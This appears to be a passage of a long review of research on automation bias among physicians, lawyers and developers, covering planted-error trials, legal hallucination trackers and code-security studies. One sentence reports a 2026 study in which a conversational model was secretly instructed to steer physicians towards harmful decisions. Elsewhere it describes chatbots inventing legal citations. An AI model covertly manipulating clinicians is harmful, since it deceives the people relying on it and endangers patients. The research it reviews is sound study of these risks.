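The Lahore trial ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025, and Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues later published it in NEJM AI. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers.

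In one trial, 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual reference sources and open a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors for half of the physicians, and none did for the other half. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

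Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. Under the plan in the AEA RCT Registry, a participant earned points for each plausible diagnosis, for the findings that supported or opposed it, for the top diagnosis and for sensible next steps. A participant could therefore choose the wrong diagnosis and still get a decent score.

Physicians scored an average of 84.9% when the language model's answers had no planted errors and 73.3% when they did. The difference was 11.6 percentage points, or 14.0 after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians who saw answers without planted errors put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

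The training didn't fully protect the physicians. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that everyone in the trial had taken it, so the results can't show whether it helped.

### The loss on the planted cases

The 14 points are an average over six cases, although the two groups received different advice in only three of them. If the planted errors had no effect on the other three, the loss on the planted cases was twice as large:

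> 14.0 / 0.5 = 28 points

The confidence interval also doubles, to about 17 to 39 points. The same reasoning, applied to the unadjusted scores, implies that physicians shown a planted error still put the right diagnosis first about 62% of the time (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). So the errors lowered accuracy a lot, but the physicians didn't accept everything they read.

The planted errors may also have affected how physicians did on the sound cases. The loss on the planted cases was less than 28 points if physicians who noticed an error then rejected good advice in the next case, and more than 28 if they became more careful and did better on the sound cases. Separate scores for the planted and sound cases would show the actual loss on each.

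About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. If the errors affected only those physicians, they lost about 40 points on the planted cases (28 / 0.7). This estimate is rough because they may not have opened the recommendation for every case, and they may have been less sure of themselves than the physicians who didn't consult it.

The 14-point loss applies to a test in which half the recommendations are wrong. If only 2% were wrong, as in the discharge letters, a loss of 28 points on each wrong one would lower the average by about half a point (0.02 × 28). Few hospitals would notice that in their overall statistics, but the patients who received the wrong diagnosis would still be harmed.

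### Harm from wrong advice and lost help from right advice

Both groups in Lahore used the model, so the 28-point difference combines the harm from bad advice with the help that good advice would have given.

Suppose the physicians scored 85% on the three cases with sound advice and 57% when the advice contained planted errors. If they would have scored 80% without advice, the errors lowered their score by 23 points, and the other 5 points of the gap came from losing the benefit of sound advice. If they would have scored 62% without advice, the errors account for only 5 points and the lost benefit for 23. The trial's results fit both possibilities equally well.

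Other experiments leave it unclear how much good advice helps. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians complex written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the 95% interval for the adjusted difference was −4 to 8 points. If sound advice helped as little in Lahore, nearly all of the gap there came from the harm done by bad advice. But in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the model's answers raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. Missing out on sound advice would explain a substantial part of the Lahore gap if such advice helped physicians there as much.

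*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested an AI system that suggested diagnoses while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. When the system's diagnosis was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% for physicians who didn't see it. This comparison changes the interpretation, because about 70% of the apparent acceptance (40.4 / 56.9) might have happened without the AI's suggestion, and the remaining 16.5 percentage points could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

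*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the level people reached alone. Because the comparison is with people working without AI, the loss of correct advice can't explain the drop.

### Would a human consultant's mistake do the same?

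Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu criticised the Lahore trial on different grounds. They argue that physicians would also do worse if a human consultant gave them the same wrong advice, so a lower score is not evidence that physicians are especially prone to accept wrong advice from a machine. An experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* supports their argument, since wrong advice did similar harm whether physicians thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

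This is a good objection to calling the effect automation bias. It matters less to a hospital that relies on doctors to catch a model's errors, because a patient who gets the wrong drug is no better off if the doctor would have believed a colleague too. The hospital might still choose a different remedy, since a course on the limits of AI probably won't be enough if its doctors defer to any confident advice.

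Zwaan and colleagues also argue that the right amount of scrutiny depends on how accurate the model is compared with the doctor, and on whether their errors are complementary, meaning that each tends to be right where the other is wrong. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor working alone is right in 75. If the doctor is also wrong in all ten cases that the model gets wrong, she can't correct any of its errors, and she makes the result worse whenever she overrules a right answer. If she is right in eight of those ten cases, together they could get 98 right, provided she could tell when to overrule the model.

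In Goh and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, well above physicians' scores with or without it. In the copilot experiment, unaided physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as the system in 40.4% of cases. An auditor who assumes it is always better for doctors to override the model more often could therefore make diagnosis less accurate.

But the argument works best when the doctor has only her own opinion to set against the model's. A check can bring in new evidence, such as a drug label that shows the right dose to a doctor who would have chosen the wrong one herself. Shared errors are therefore a reason to check an outside source, as well as a reason for the doctor to be less confident in her own first answer. The Lahore researchers had also planned errors that trained doctors could identify, so scrutiny should have helped in those three cases, however accurate ChatGPT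 is in general.

In *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, published in BMJ Quality & Safety, Rodman and Zwaan want researchers to ask the broader question of whether a person and a model together do better than human reasoning alone. The Lahore trial can't show this because it had no unaided group.

The summary of the Lahore team's next trial doesn't mention this critique, but it describes the aim in similar terms, as "matching scrutiny to LLM recommendation accuracy".

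### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether behavioral nudges could reduce automation bias. They asked 72 physicians with AI training to evaluate six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. The study had no group without the model and no group that received only sound advice.

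The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

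Scores could have improved with or without better checking. A physician who saw a red light might have reread the patient's history and found the error, or she might have ignored the recommendation without reading it. A green light might also have led her to trust a sound recommendation. Any of these would have raised her score, and the published average combines all six cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the three with planted errors. If all of it did, the gain was about 15 points on each of those three. If some came from green lights on sound answers, the physicians may have recognised fewer additional errors than the headline figure suggests.

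The benchmark figure also makes the result harder to interpret, because it describes ChatGPT's performance on ordinary questions, whereas half the recommendations in the trial contained a planted error. A high figure alone could have made physicians too trusting. The researchers tested the figure and the lights only together, so we can't tell whether the lights would have had a larger effect alone or whether the combination was necessary.

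The traffic light also comes from AI models. If all three rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a wrong diagnosis could get a green light, and the physician might check it less than she would without the signal. Averaging can also hide disagreement. Ratings of 90, 90 and 30 average 70, although the 30 may come from the only model that detected the error.

An auditor could test whether the signal improves checking or replaces it by deliberately giving some wrong answers a green light and some sound answers a red one. The auditor would also need to log which records each physician opened. If physicians opened more records after a red light and then kept the sound answers, the signal would have prompted them to check. If they mostly followed the colour, they would be relying on the light to decide. That could still protect patients if the light were accurate enough, but the hospital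 would then have to test the light and stop describing the physician as an independent safeguard.

### Experience

The clearest evidence about experience predates language models. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read the set of mammograms mentioned earlier and assign each image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. The first ten suggestions they saw were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it.

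*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with 20 radiology residents, doctors training to become radiologists. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, which two radiologists reviewed and corrected. Each report had two versions, one with a suitable AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each report and recommended a biopsy, more imaging, early follow-up or routine screening.

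| Readers | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dratsch: inexperienced radiologists** | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| **Dratsch: moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| **Dratsch: very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| **Dusunceli Atman: residents in years 1 to 3** | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
| **Dusunceli Atman: residents in years 4 and 5** | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.3 |

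Dratsch and colleagues' three groups of radiologists had almost the same accuracy when the suggestions were right, so a test with only correct suggestions would have made experience look irrelevant. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but their accuracy was still almost 37 percentage points lower than with correct suggestions.

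The last row doesn't show that two more years of training solve the problem. The advanced residents worked from written descriptions of the findings, while the radiologists had to interpret the images themselves. A large error in the risk estimate may be obvious to someone who is given the findings and knows what they mean. The residents also answered an online form without supervision, so they may have taken extra time or looked things up. Each group had only ten residents.

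The early-stage residents did worst on malignant cases, where an error would be most dangerous. They chose the right management for 92% of these cases with a suitable estimate and 48% with a misleading one. Some of their mistakes reflect limited knowledge, since even with a suitable estimate they put only 44% of the malignant cases in the right BI-RADS group. As in Lahore, nobody worked without AI advice, so the difference between 92% and 48% again combines the harm from misleading estimates with the loss of help from suitable ones.

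On a scale from 1 to 5, the residents' median confidence in the AI was 4 when its estimate was right and 2 when it was wrong. But even when they chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they followed the estimate in 19.4% of their management decisions. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues call this a delegation of responsibility, but they didn't ask the residents for their reasons.

Experience may help doctors less when a model has been instructed to mislead them. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026) tested 225 physicians with a model secretly instructed to steer them towards harmful decisions, and found that experience gave them no clear protection.

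Experienced readers can also miss what the AI fails to mention. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Because the same readers worked both ways, the drop means that the AI made them worse at finding these cancers, rather than just failing to help. Eye tracking showed that the readers' gaze changed only when the prompts were incorrect. Gaze data come closer to recording whether readers checked the AI than diagnosis scores do. However, the test had few readers and an unusually high share of AI errors.

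### Medical students who changed their minds

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) tested 185 second-year medical students rather than doctors. The students heard a lecture on AI and its limits, then received a case to diagnose. They ranked the possible diagnoses, questioned a chatbot and ranked them again. The rankings became more accurate for 65 students, became less accurate for 26 and stayed equally accurate for the other 94.

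The weakest students improved most. The chatbot may have filled gaps in their knowledge, but some of the improvement could be regression to the mean or the result of thinking about the case a second time. The study had no group that revised its rankings without the chatbot, so it can't rule out either of those effects. Hayden and colleagues didn't plant errors in the replies, so the 26 may have misunderstood a correct reply instead of accepting a wrong one.

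Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students couldn't reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, but the ratings aren't quite enough to show that. A student who changes her ranking after talking to a chatbot can truthfully call it influential without knowing whether the new ranking is better. To test whether students could tell, the researchers would have had to ask them how confident they were in their new rankings, or whether they thought the chatbot was right.

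### Findings that agree across designs

The experiments' results are most consistent in the direction of the effect. In the Lahore trial, the mammography test and the residents' simulation, doctors made worse decisions with wrong advice than with right advice. In the eye-tracking experiment and the simulation with 223 health professionals, people given wrong advice performed even worse than people working alone. A peculiarity of one chatbot, one country or one kind of case is unlikely to explain all of these results.

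The studies agree less about the size of the loss, which runs from 1.3 to 59.9 points in the table. The Lahore figure depends on assumptions about the sound cases and about who opened the recommendations. An average across these studies would be almost meaningless because they differ in difficulty, in the proportion of wrong advice and in the outcome they scored.

The results are also consistent with models being helpful. The 46 physicians became more accurate overall, even though they sometimes gave up right answers for wrong ones, and more than twice as many students improved as got worse. But Goh and colleagues found no clear benefit, so a model that scores well alone may not help the people using it. More experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice in both breast-imaging experiments, but experience had no clear benefit for the physicians facing a deliberately misleading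 model.

Most of these studies measured over-reliance or its effect on accuracy, not whether doctors checked the answers, and the consultation notes that Tao and colleagues analysed couldn't show this either. The laboratory results are a good reason to test a hospital's own doctors and record what they open and look up, but we can't use them to predict how often those doctors will accept answers without checking.

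## What tests and records show in law and software

Most of the evidence about doctors comes from experiments, but the most visible evidence about lawyers comes from court records. This is because a lawyer who cites an invented case makes the mistake in public, where an opponent or a judge may find it.

### Court filings that cite invented cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI made up. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database held 2,203 cases in October, 1,264 of them from 2026. By 23 November it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A separate British list, described in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

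Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Some of these litigants don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, and many can't afford a commercial legal database. Lawyers have less excuse, since looking up a case takes a minute or two.

An invented case in a filing is unusually good evidence of blind trust because it is so easy to check whether a case exists. A pharmacist can check a dose and still get it wrong, but a lawyer who searches for a case that doesn't exist will almost certainly notice, so if the case is in the filing, probably nobody looked. The evidence is weaker for the 933 matters in Demir's count in which someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support, because a lawyer could have read the authority in a hurry and misunderstood it.

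Some lawyers cite made-up cases even after a warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an attorney whom the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned in April 2026. After learning that he had cited a made-up precedent, he promised not to do it again, then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. The article also reports a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The warning made students significantly more likely to verify the summaries but had no significant effect on whether they checked the maths. Some said they already trusted AI with maths, and some said they were short of time.

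### Why the trackers give no rate

The database shows that blind trust occurs, but not how often. Suppose chatbots put invented cases into 50,000 draft filings in 2026. Charlotin had logged 1,390 decisions for the year by 23 November. If courts noticed every invented case that reached them, filers missed about 3% (1,390 / 50,000). If courts noticed only one in ten, filers missed about 28%. The 50,000 is also a guess, because nobody knows how many filings people draft with AI or how many of those drafts contain an invented case. Charlotin states in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't cover all fake citations or all use of AI in filings.

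Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, given how many documents courts receive, but the database can't confirm it.

The trend is hard to interpret too. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, and the fourth quarter had 117 by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. But lawyers may also have become more careful, or judges may write fewer decisions about a problem that no longer surprises them. Filings may also contain fewer invented cases and more misdescribed real ones, which judges are less likely to notice.

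In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) say the number of such filings is growing steadily. But their graph shows a cumulative total, which can't fall, and their data may not cover the decline. They also asked eight generations of ChatGPT to draft the same 92 legal documents. The share of citations that were invented, or that paired one case's name with another's reference, fell from about 25% in early models to 1.23% in the best version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. The newer models also put more citations in each document and chose less famous cases, which take longer to check. The newest model tested dates from late 2025, so the models people used in 2026 may have been better.

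### Two studies of law students

Four professors at the University of Minnesota ran a randomised trial with about 100 upper-level law students. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the school's own summary, describes a series of tasks that included summarising legal sources, applying them to a client's problem and revising a memo. Students who used AI to summarise the sources did 50% to 70% better than those who worked without it, and they finished sooner. They also did better on the next task, which everyone completed without AI.

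In the last task, which is the most relevant to blind trust, all the students used AI to revise a memo they had already written. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. The summary suggests that AI replaced careful thinking in these cases. A student who had written a good analysis may have accepted a revision that dropped an important qualification.

The scores alone don't show whether students accepted harmful changes unread. Both changes could be partly regression to the mean, which the trial can't rule out because it had no group that revised without AI. The researchers could have planted a few harmful changes in the suggested revision and recorded which ones students kept. Comparing each student's first and final memo would also show whether a strong memo got worse because of the AI's changes or the student's own.

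Armin Alimardani of the University of Wollongong studied ordinary coursework and described the results in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Students on a law and technology course wrote a report on self-driving vehicles. They had practised using AI and verifying its output, and the instructions encouraged them to use it. Of the 72 students, 28 agreed to include their assignments in the study.

Completely invented sources were rare. More often, the source was real but didn't support the student's claim. One student wrote that self-driving vehicles could remove up to nine out of ten cars in urban areas. The source's figure applied only to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Another student gave the right figure for the material that driverless trucks had moved, but added a time period that wasn't in the source.

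Alimardani suggests that "verification drift" may explain why trained students made such mistakes. They begin cautiously but gradually come to believe that checking is unnecessary, because the AI sounds confident and gets many details right. This is plausible, but he didn't measure it. A finished assignment doesn't show whether the student checked the first ten claims and then stopped, checked none of them, or checked them all badly. Testing for drift would require planting equally difficult errors early and late in the work and logging which sources each student opened.

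Some students may instead have checked and missed the errors. The lecturer was looking for errors, yet he overlooked several at first and found them only after spending hours on each assignment comparing every claim with its source. A busy lawyer might also decide that ordinary research is quicker than verifying an AI's.

Neither study planted errors, and neither tested practising lawyers. They can't be used to estimate how often a solicitor would catch a wrong answer.

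### Software that checks citations

If lawyers don't check citations, a firm might use software to do it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested such software on 1,300 short texts. Of these, 1,000 were excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were common. They planted errors in half of the excerpts, including invented citations, real citations under the wrong case name, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misdescribed decisions. The other 300 texts were statements by language models about what a court had decided, and most were wrong.

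The most sensitive checker used GPT-5 in a program that let it search legal databases and the web. It found 84.4% of the errors planted in the test set, compared with 58.2% for GPT-5 without these tools, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Claude Code, an Anthropic product running Opus 4.8, found fewer of the errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in a typical brief. About a quarter of the citations in the whole data set were wrong. If the test set had the same proportion and each flag concerned one citation, the GPT-5 checker flagged roughly 40% of the correct citations and Claude Code about 6%. Suppose a lawyer checks a brief with 100 citations, one of which is wrong:

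| Checker | Chance of flagging the wrong citation | Correct citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 with search tools** | 84% | About 40 |
| **Claude Code with Opus 4.8** | 63% | About 6 |

A lawyer who has to investigate 40 false alarms may soon start to ignore them. Some of these alarms reflect gaps in the free databases. A lookup in CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, failed to find 132 of the correct citations in the test set. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of these, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged almost two-thirds.

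Most of the checkers found over 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names, but the weaker ones found only about half of the altered quotations and misdescribed decisions. GPT-5 found 83.2% of the misdescribed decisions and 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, its lowest rate for any type of error. Many page numbers are available only in commercial databases. The researchers consider misdescribed decisions the most likely to distort the outcome of a case. A checker that removes the invented cases could therefore leave a lawyer with errors that are harder to notice and more harmful.

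Demir's experiment suggests that models struggle with misdescribed decisions partly because they often choose a listed answer even when none is right. He gave models passages from US court opinions and asked which of several listed holdings (a court's rulings on a legal point) each cited case supported. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he had removed the right holding, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six models that generate text chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these questions. Demir also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them chose a wrong holding in 30% of the same questions, and it answered "none" in 26% of the questions where the right holding was present.

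### Trust in the checker

Once a firm adds a checker, the auditor has to ask whether lawyers trust the checker too much. The test needs right and wrong citations, some with a flag and some without:

| | The checker flags the citation | The checker doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **The citation is wrong** | Does the lawyer investigate, or dismiss another alarm? | Does the lawyer open the case anyway? |
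| **The citation is right** | Does the lawyer delete a good authority without looking? | How much time does the lawyer save? |

A wrong citation is most dangerous when the checker doesn't flag it, because a lawyer may assume it was verified. But the checker may have stopped before finishing its work. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson examined invented citations, mismatched names and altered quotations that GPT-5 had missed, and found that 36.7% of the misses occurred because the program reached its limit of 30 steps before finishing. A firm should therefore make the software distinguish citations it has verified from those it hasn't reached.

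The auditor also has to decide whether using the checker counts as a check. Searching a database of real opinions is an independent way to find out whether a case exists, so a lawyer could reasonably use a reliable checker for that. The lawyer would still need to read the case to know whether it supports the argument, at least until the firm has shown that its checker can judge this well enough.

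### Security faults in professional developers' code

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with 47 students and professionals. Those with access to Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, wrote significantly less secure code than those without it and were more likely to overestimate how secure their code was. Other early experiments found less harm. One with 58 students put the increase in critical security faults at no more than 10%, and another with 25 people found that an assistant improved security on harder problems.

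Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested 44 professional developers recruited through a freelancing website. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on GPT-4o at the time, and a different task without AI. One task was to connect a program securely to a server, and the other was to let a program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. For each task, 22 developers had Copilot. All of them could search the internet, with or without Copilot, and knew that the researchers would assess security.

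| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| **Server task: working code** | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| **Server task: average time** | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
| **Server task: outdated or unspecified security protocol** | 19 | 18 |
| **Server task: no check that the server's name matches its certificate** | 22 | 22 |
| **Gmail task: working code** | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| **Either task: fully secure code** | 0 | 0 |

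Developers working without Copilot also wrote insecure code, so the faults aren't evidence that Copilot caused them. An auditor who saw only the right-hand column might miss this and conclude that developers had accepted insecure code from Copilot without checking it. None of the 44 developers checked the server's name, probably because many didn't know they had to.

The study doesn't rule out over-reliance either. The standard for "fully secure" was so high that nobody in either group met it, so that measure couldn't show whether Copilot made security worse. The researchers also assessed security only in code that worked or nearly worked. More unaided developers failed the Gmail task, so the comparison probably excluded some of the weakest unaided developers but included similarly weak developers who used Copilot.

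To show over-reliance, a researcher would need a fault that similar developers could find, and a record of whether the developer read the documentation, tested Copilot's suggestion or just accepted it. Mousavi and colleagues recorded the developers' screens, but used the recordings to enforce the study's rules and to recover Copilot requests missing from the chat logs.

Judging by those requests, few of the developers were thinking about security. Only seven mentioned it, and five of them had copied the words from the task description. One of the other two asked Copilot to review the code, received advice on storing credentials safely and finished without acting on it. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert and got code that accepted any certificate, even a forged one. Copilot corrected this when asked to double-check.

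The researchers later asked Copilot for a security review in 38 of the saved conversations. It corrected 13 of the 14 outdated or unspecified protocols but only 42% of the missing name checks. It missed several faults in the Gmail task altogether. A developer who relied on this second answer would still have shipped insecure code.

Most developers also thought their code was secure. Only three people without Copilot and one with it said their server code was insecure. For the Gmail task, five without Copilot and two with it said their code was insecure. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the study didn't reproduce Perry and colleagues' finding that an assistant makes developers more overconfident.

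*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment that comes closer to an audit of blind trust. Serafini and colleagues gave developers ChatGPT answers that they had manipulated to include insecure code. The developers often trusted suggestions such as MD5, an outdated way to protect passwords, without properly verifying them. Security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code.

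Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them write code with an AI assistant. None included security requirements in the first request, even those who had just explained the relevant risks in the interview, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain the omission. But leaving security out of a request isn't blind trust if the developer checks the code for it afterwards, and the researchers found that developers now tend to think about security at that stage. Their reviews were not always consistent, partly because of deadline pressure.

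### How developers oversee software agents

Copilot's suggestions are often short enough to read before accepting. A software agent can plan a task, change many files and run tests by itself, so the developer has much more to review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used agents at least weekly. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most of the checking came afterwards, and it often involved shortcuts:

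| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| **Reviewing the agent's plan instead of its code** | The agent departs from the plan |
| **Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct** | The tests don't cover the fault |
| **Skimming the changes and the agent's summary** | The fault is in a line that looks ordinary |
| **Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area** | The developer can't recognise a mistake |

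Accepting code without reading it is not always blind trust, because running a good set of tests is a real check and may find more faults than reading would. The check is much weaker if the agent also wrote the tests, because the agent may have misunderstood the task in the same way both times. One developer argued that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. An auditor could plant a fault that passes every test and see whether anyone catches it.

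Care also varied with the task. One developer approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while others let agents work freely on prototypes, which is sensible if the prototype never reaches customers. Another developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He read every line and said they "looked legit". A log would record a complete review, although he may not have known enough to recognise a fault.

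One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing answers this way can help if the agents make different mistakes. In Demir's experiment, accepting a model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved the number of wrong citations.

The interviews record what developers say they do, but they don't measure how many faults developers miss. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and nearly all the developers used the tools often and had generous access to them. Acceptance logs could cover far more people, but they wouldn't show whether a developer had read the code or only the test results.

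### Language models that trust other tools

Some developers also ask one language model to review code that another has written. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) shows that such a reviewer can defer to a tool as people do. The researchers gave models 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. Some of the code came with notes from an analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The researchers made some of these notes false. A false assurance reported a safety check that was missing, and a false alarm reported that a check was missing when it was there.

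False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. The size of the effect varied, and four of the seven models in a follow-up showed a drop of 13 to 19 points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. The models usually had the code they needed to test both kinds of claim, but they disputed false alarms far more often. A model told that a check was missing would look for it and find it, but was more likely to move on if told that the check was there.

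Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help. The best instruction worked in the first set of tests but failed on new code. A separate request to verify each note before the audit worked better. It raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but another model's gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

A developer who reads "no problems found" may be relying on a reviewer that accepted the same claim from another tool. Adding reviewers doesn't help much if none of them checks the code. An audit of this kind of review should include a vulnerable function falsely described as safe, and record whether the model or the developer looks for the missing check. The experiment tested only models, so it doesn't show how developers would respond.

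### Comparing the evidence in law and software

The legal evidence shows more clearly that blind trust occurs in real work. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing probably didn't look it up, and these filings have real consequences. But the records don't show how often this happens, most of them concern people who aren't lawyers, and the two studies of law students didn't measure whether the students checked the answers.

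The software evidence is better suited to finding causes because Mousavi and colleagues tested professionals with and without the assistant, and Serafini and colleagues controlled the wrong answers. But these studies took place outside the developers' normal work, and the evidence about daily practice comes mostly from interviews.

Part of the difference is that legal citations are easier to verify. Anyone with access to a complete database can check whether a case exists, and a log can show whether the lawyer opened it. A law firm could therefore test its lawyers on invented cases with little effort. Mousavi and colleagues, by contrast, needed two security specialists to review every program by hand because existing tools missed many of the faults. Testing lawyers on misdescribed decisions would be closer to testing developers on security, since an expert would have to read each case and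 decide what it supports.

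## What these audits cannot establish

A hospital can verify its reference answers, try out its probes and test many doctors, and still measure a catch rate that differs from the one on the ward. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't make the test more like ordinary work.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Half of the recommendations in the Lahore trial's error group were wrong, whereas about 2% of the hospital's letters contain a serious error. Suppose doctors catch 60% of the wrong answers in a test. Of 1,000 ordinary letters, 20 would contain a serious error, and the hospital would expect the doctors to miss 8 of them. If the doctors caught only 30% in ordinary work, they would miss 14, which is 75% more than the hospital expected.

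The best evidence that experts miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of all the images they read showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read just the 100 added images in one sitting, so half the images showed cancer, and they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers the group had missed in ordinary work.

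The rarity of a target seems mainly to change how much evidence people want before they report it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Professionals didn't differ reliably from novices.

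The effect may be weaker on a ward than in a laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and doctors seldom get such feedback on the letters they sign. Smaller studies also tended to report more extreme effects, which may indicate publication bias. All of this research is about searching images, whereas a doctor reading a letter can look up a dose. Computer advice may also change the effect. In a mammogram task by Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), rarity made no difference once people had computer prompts and were looking for a range of targets, although they missed many cancers when the prompt was wrong. An auditor therefore can't apply a correction from radiology to discharge letters.

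The auditor can test directly whether experts miss more errors when errors are rarer, by giving one group drafts of which half are wrong and another group drafts of which 5% are wrong. If the second group misses a larger share of the wrong drafts, experts probably catch an even smaller share when only 2% of drafts are wrong.

Planting errors in daily work measures the catch rate at a realistic error frequency, but may also raise the catch rate. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary displays. The students found more of the Ts in these displays when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and gave feedback on each extra one. But when other participants had to look for both T and O, the benefit depended on how often the extra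 displays showed each letter. A hospital that plants mostly wrong doses might make its doctors better at finding wrong doses but no better at noticing a missing allergy. Having a second person read everything may work just as well as planting errors, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

### People check more when someone is watching

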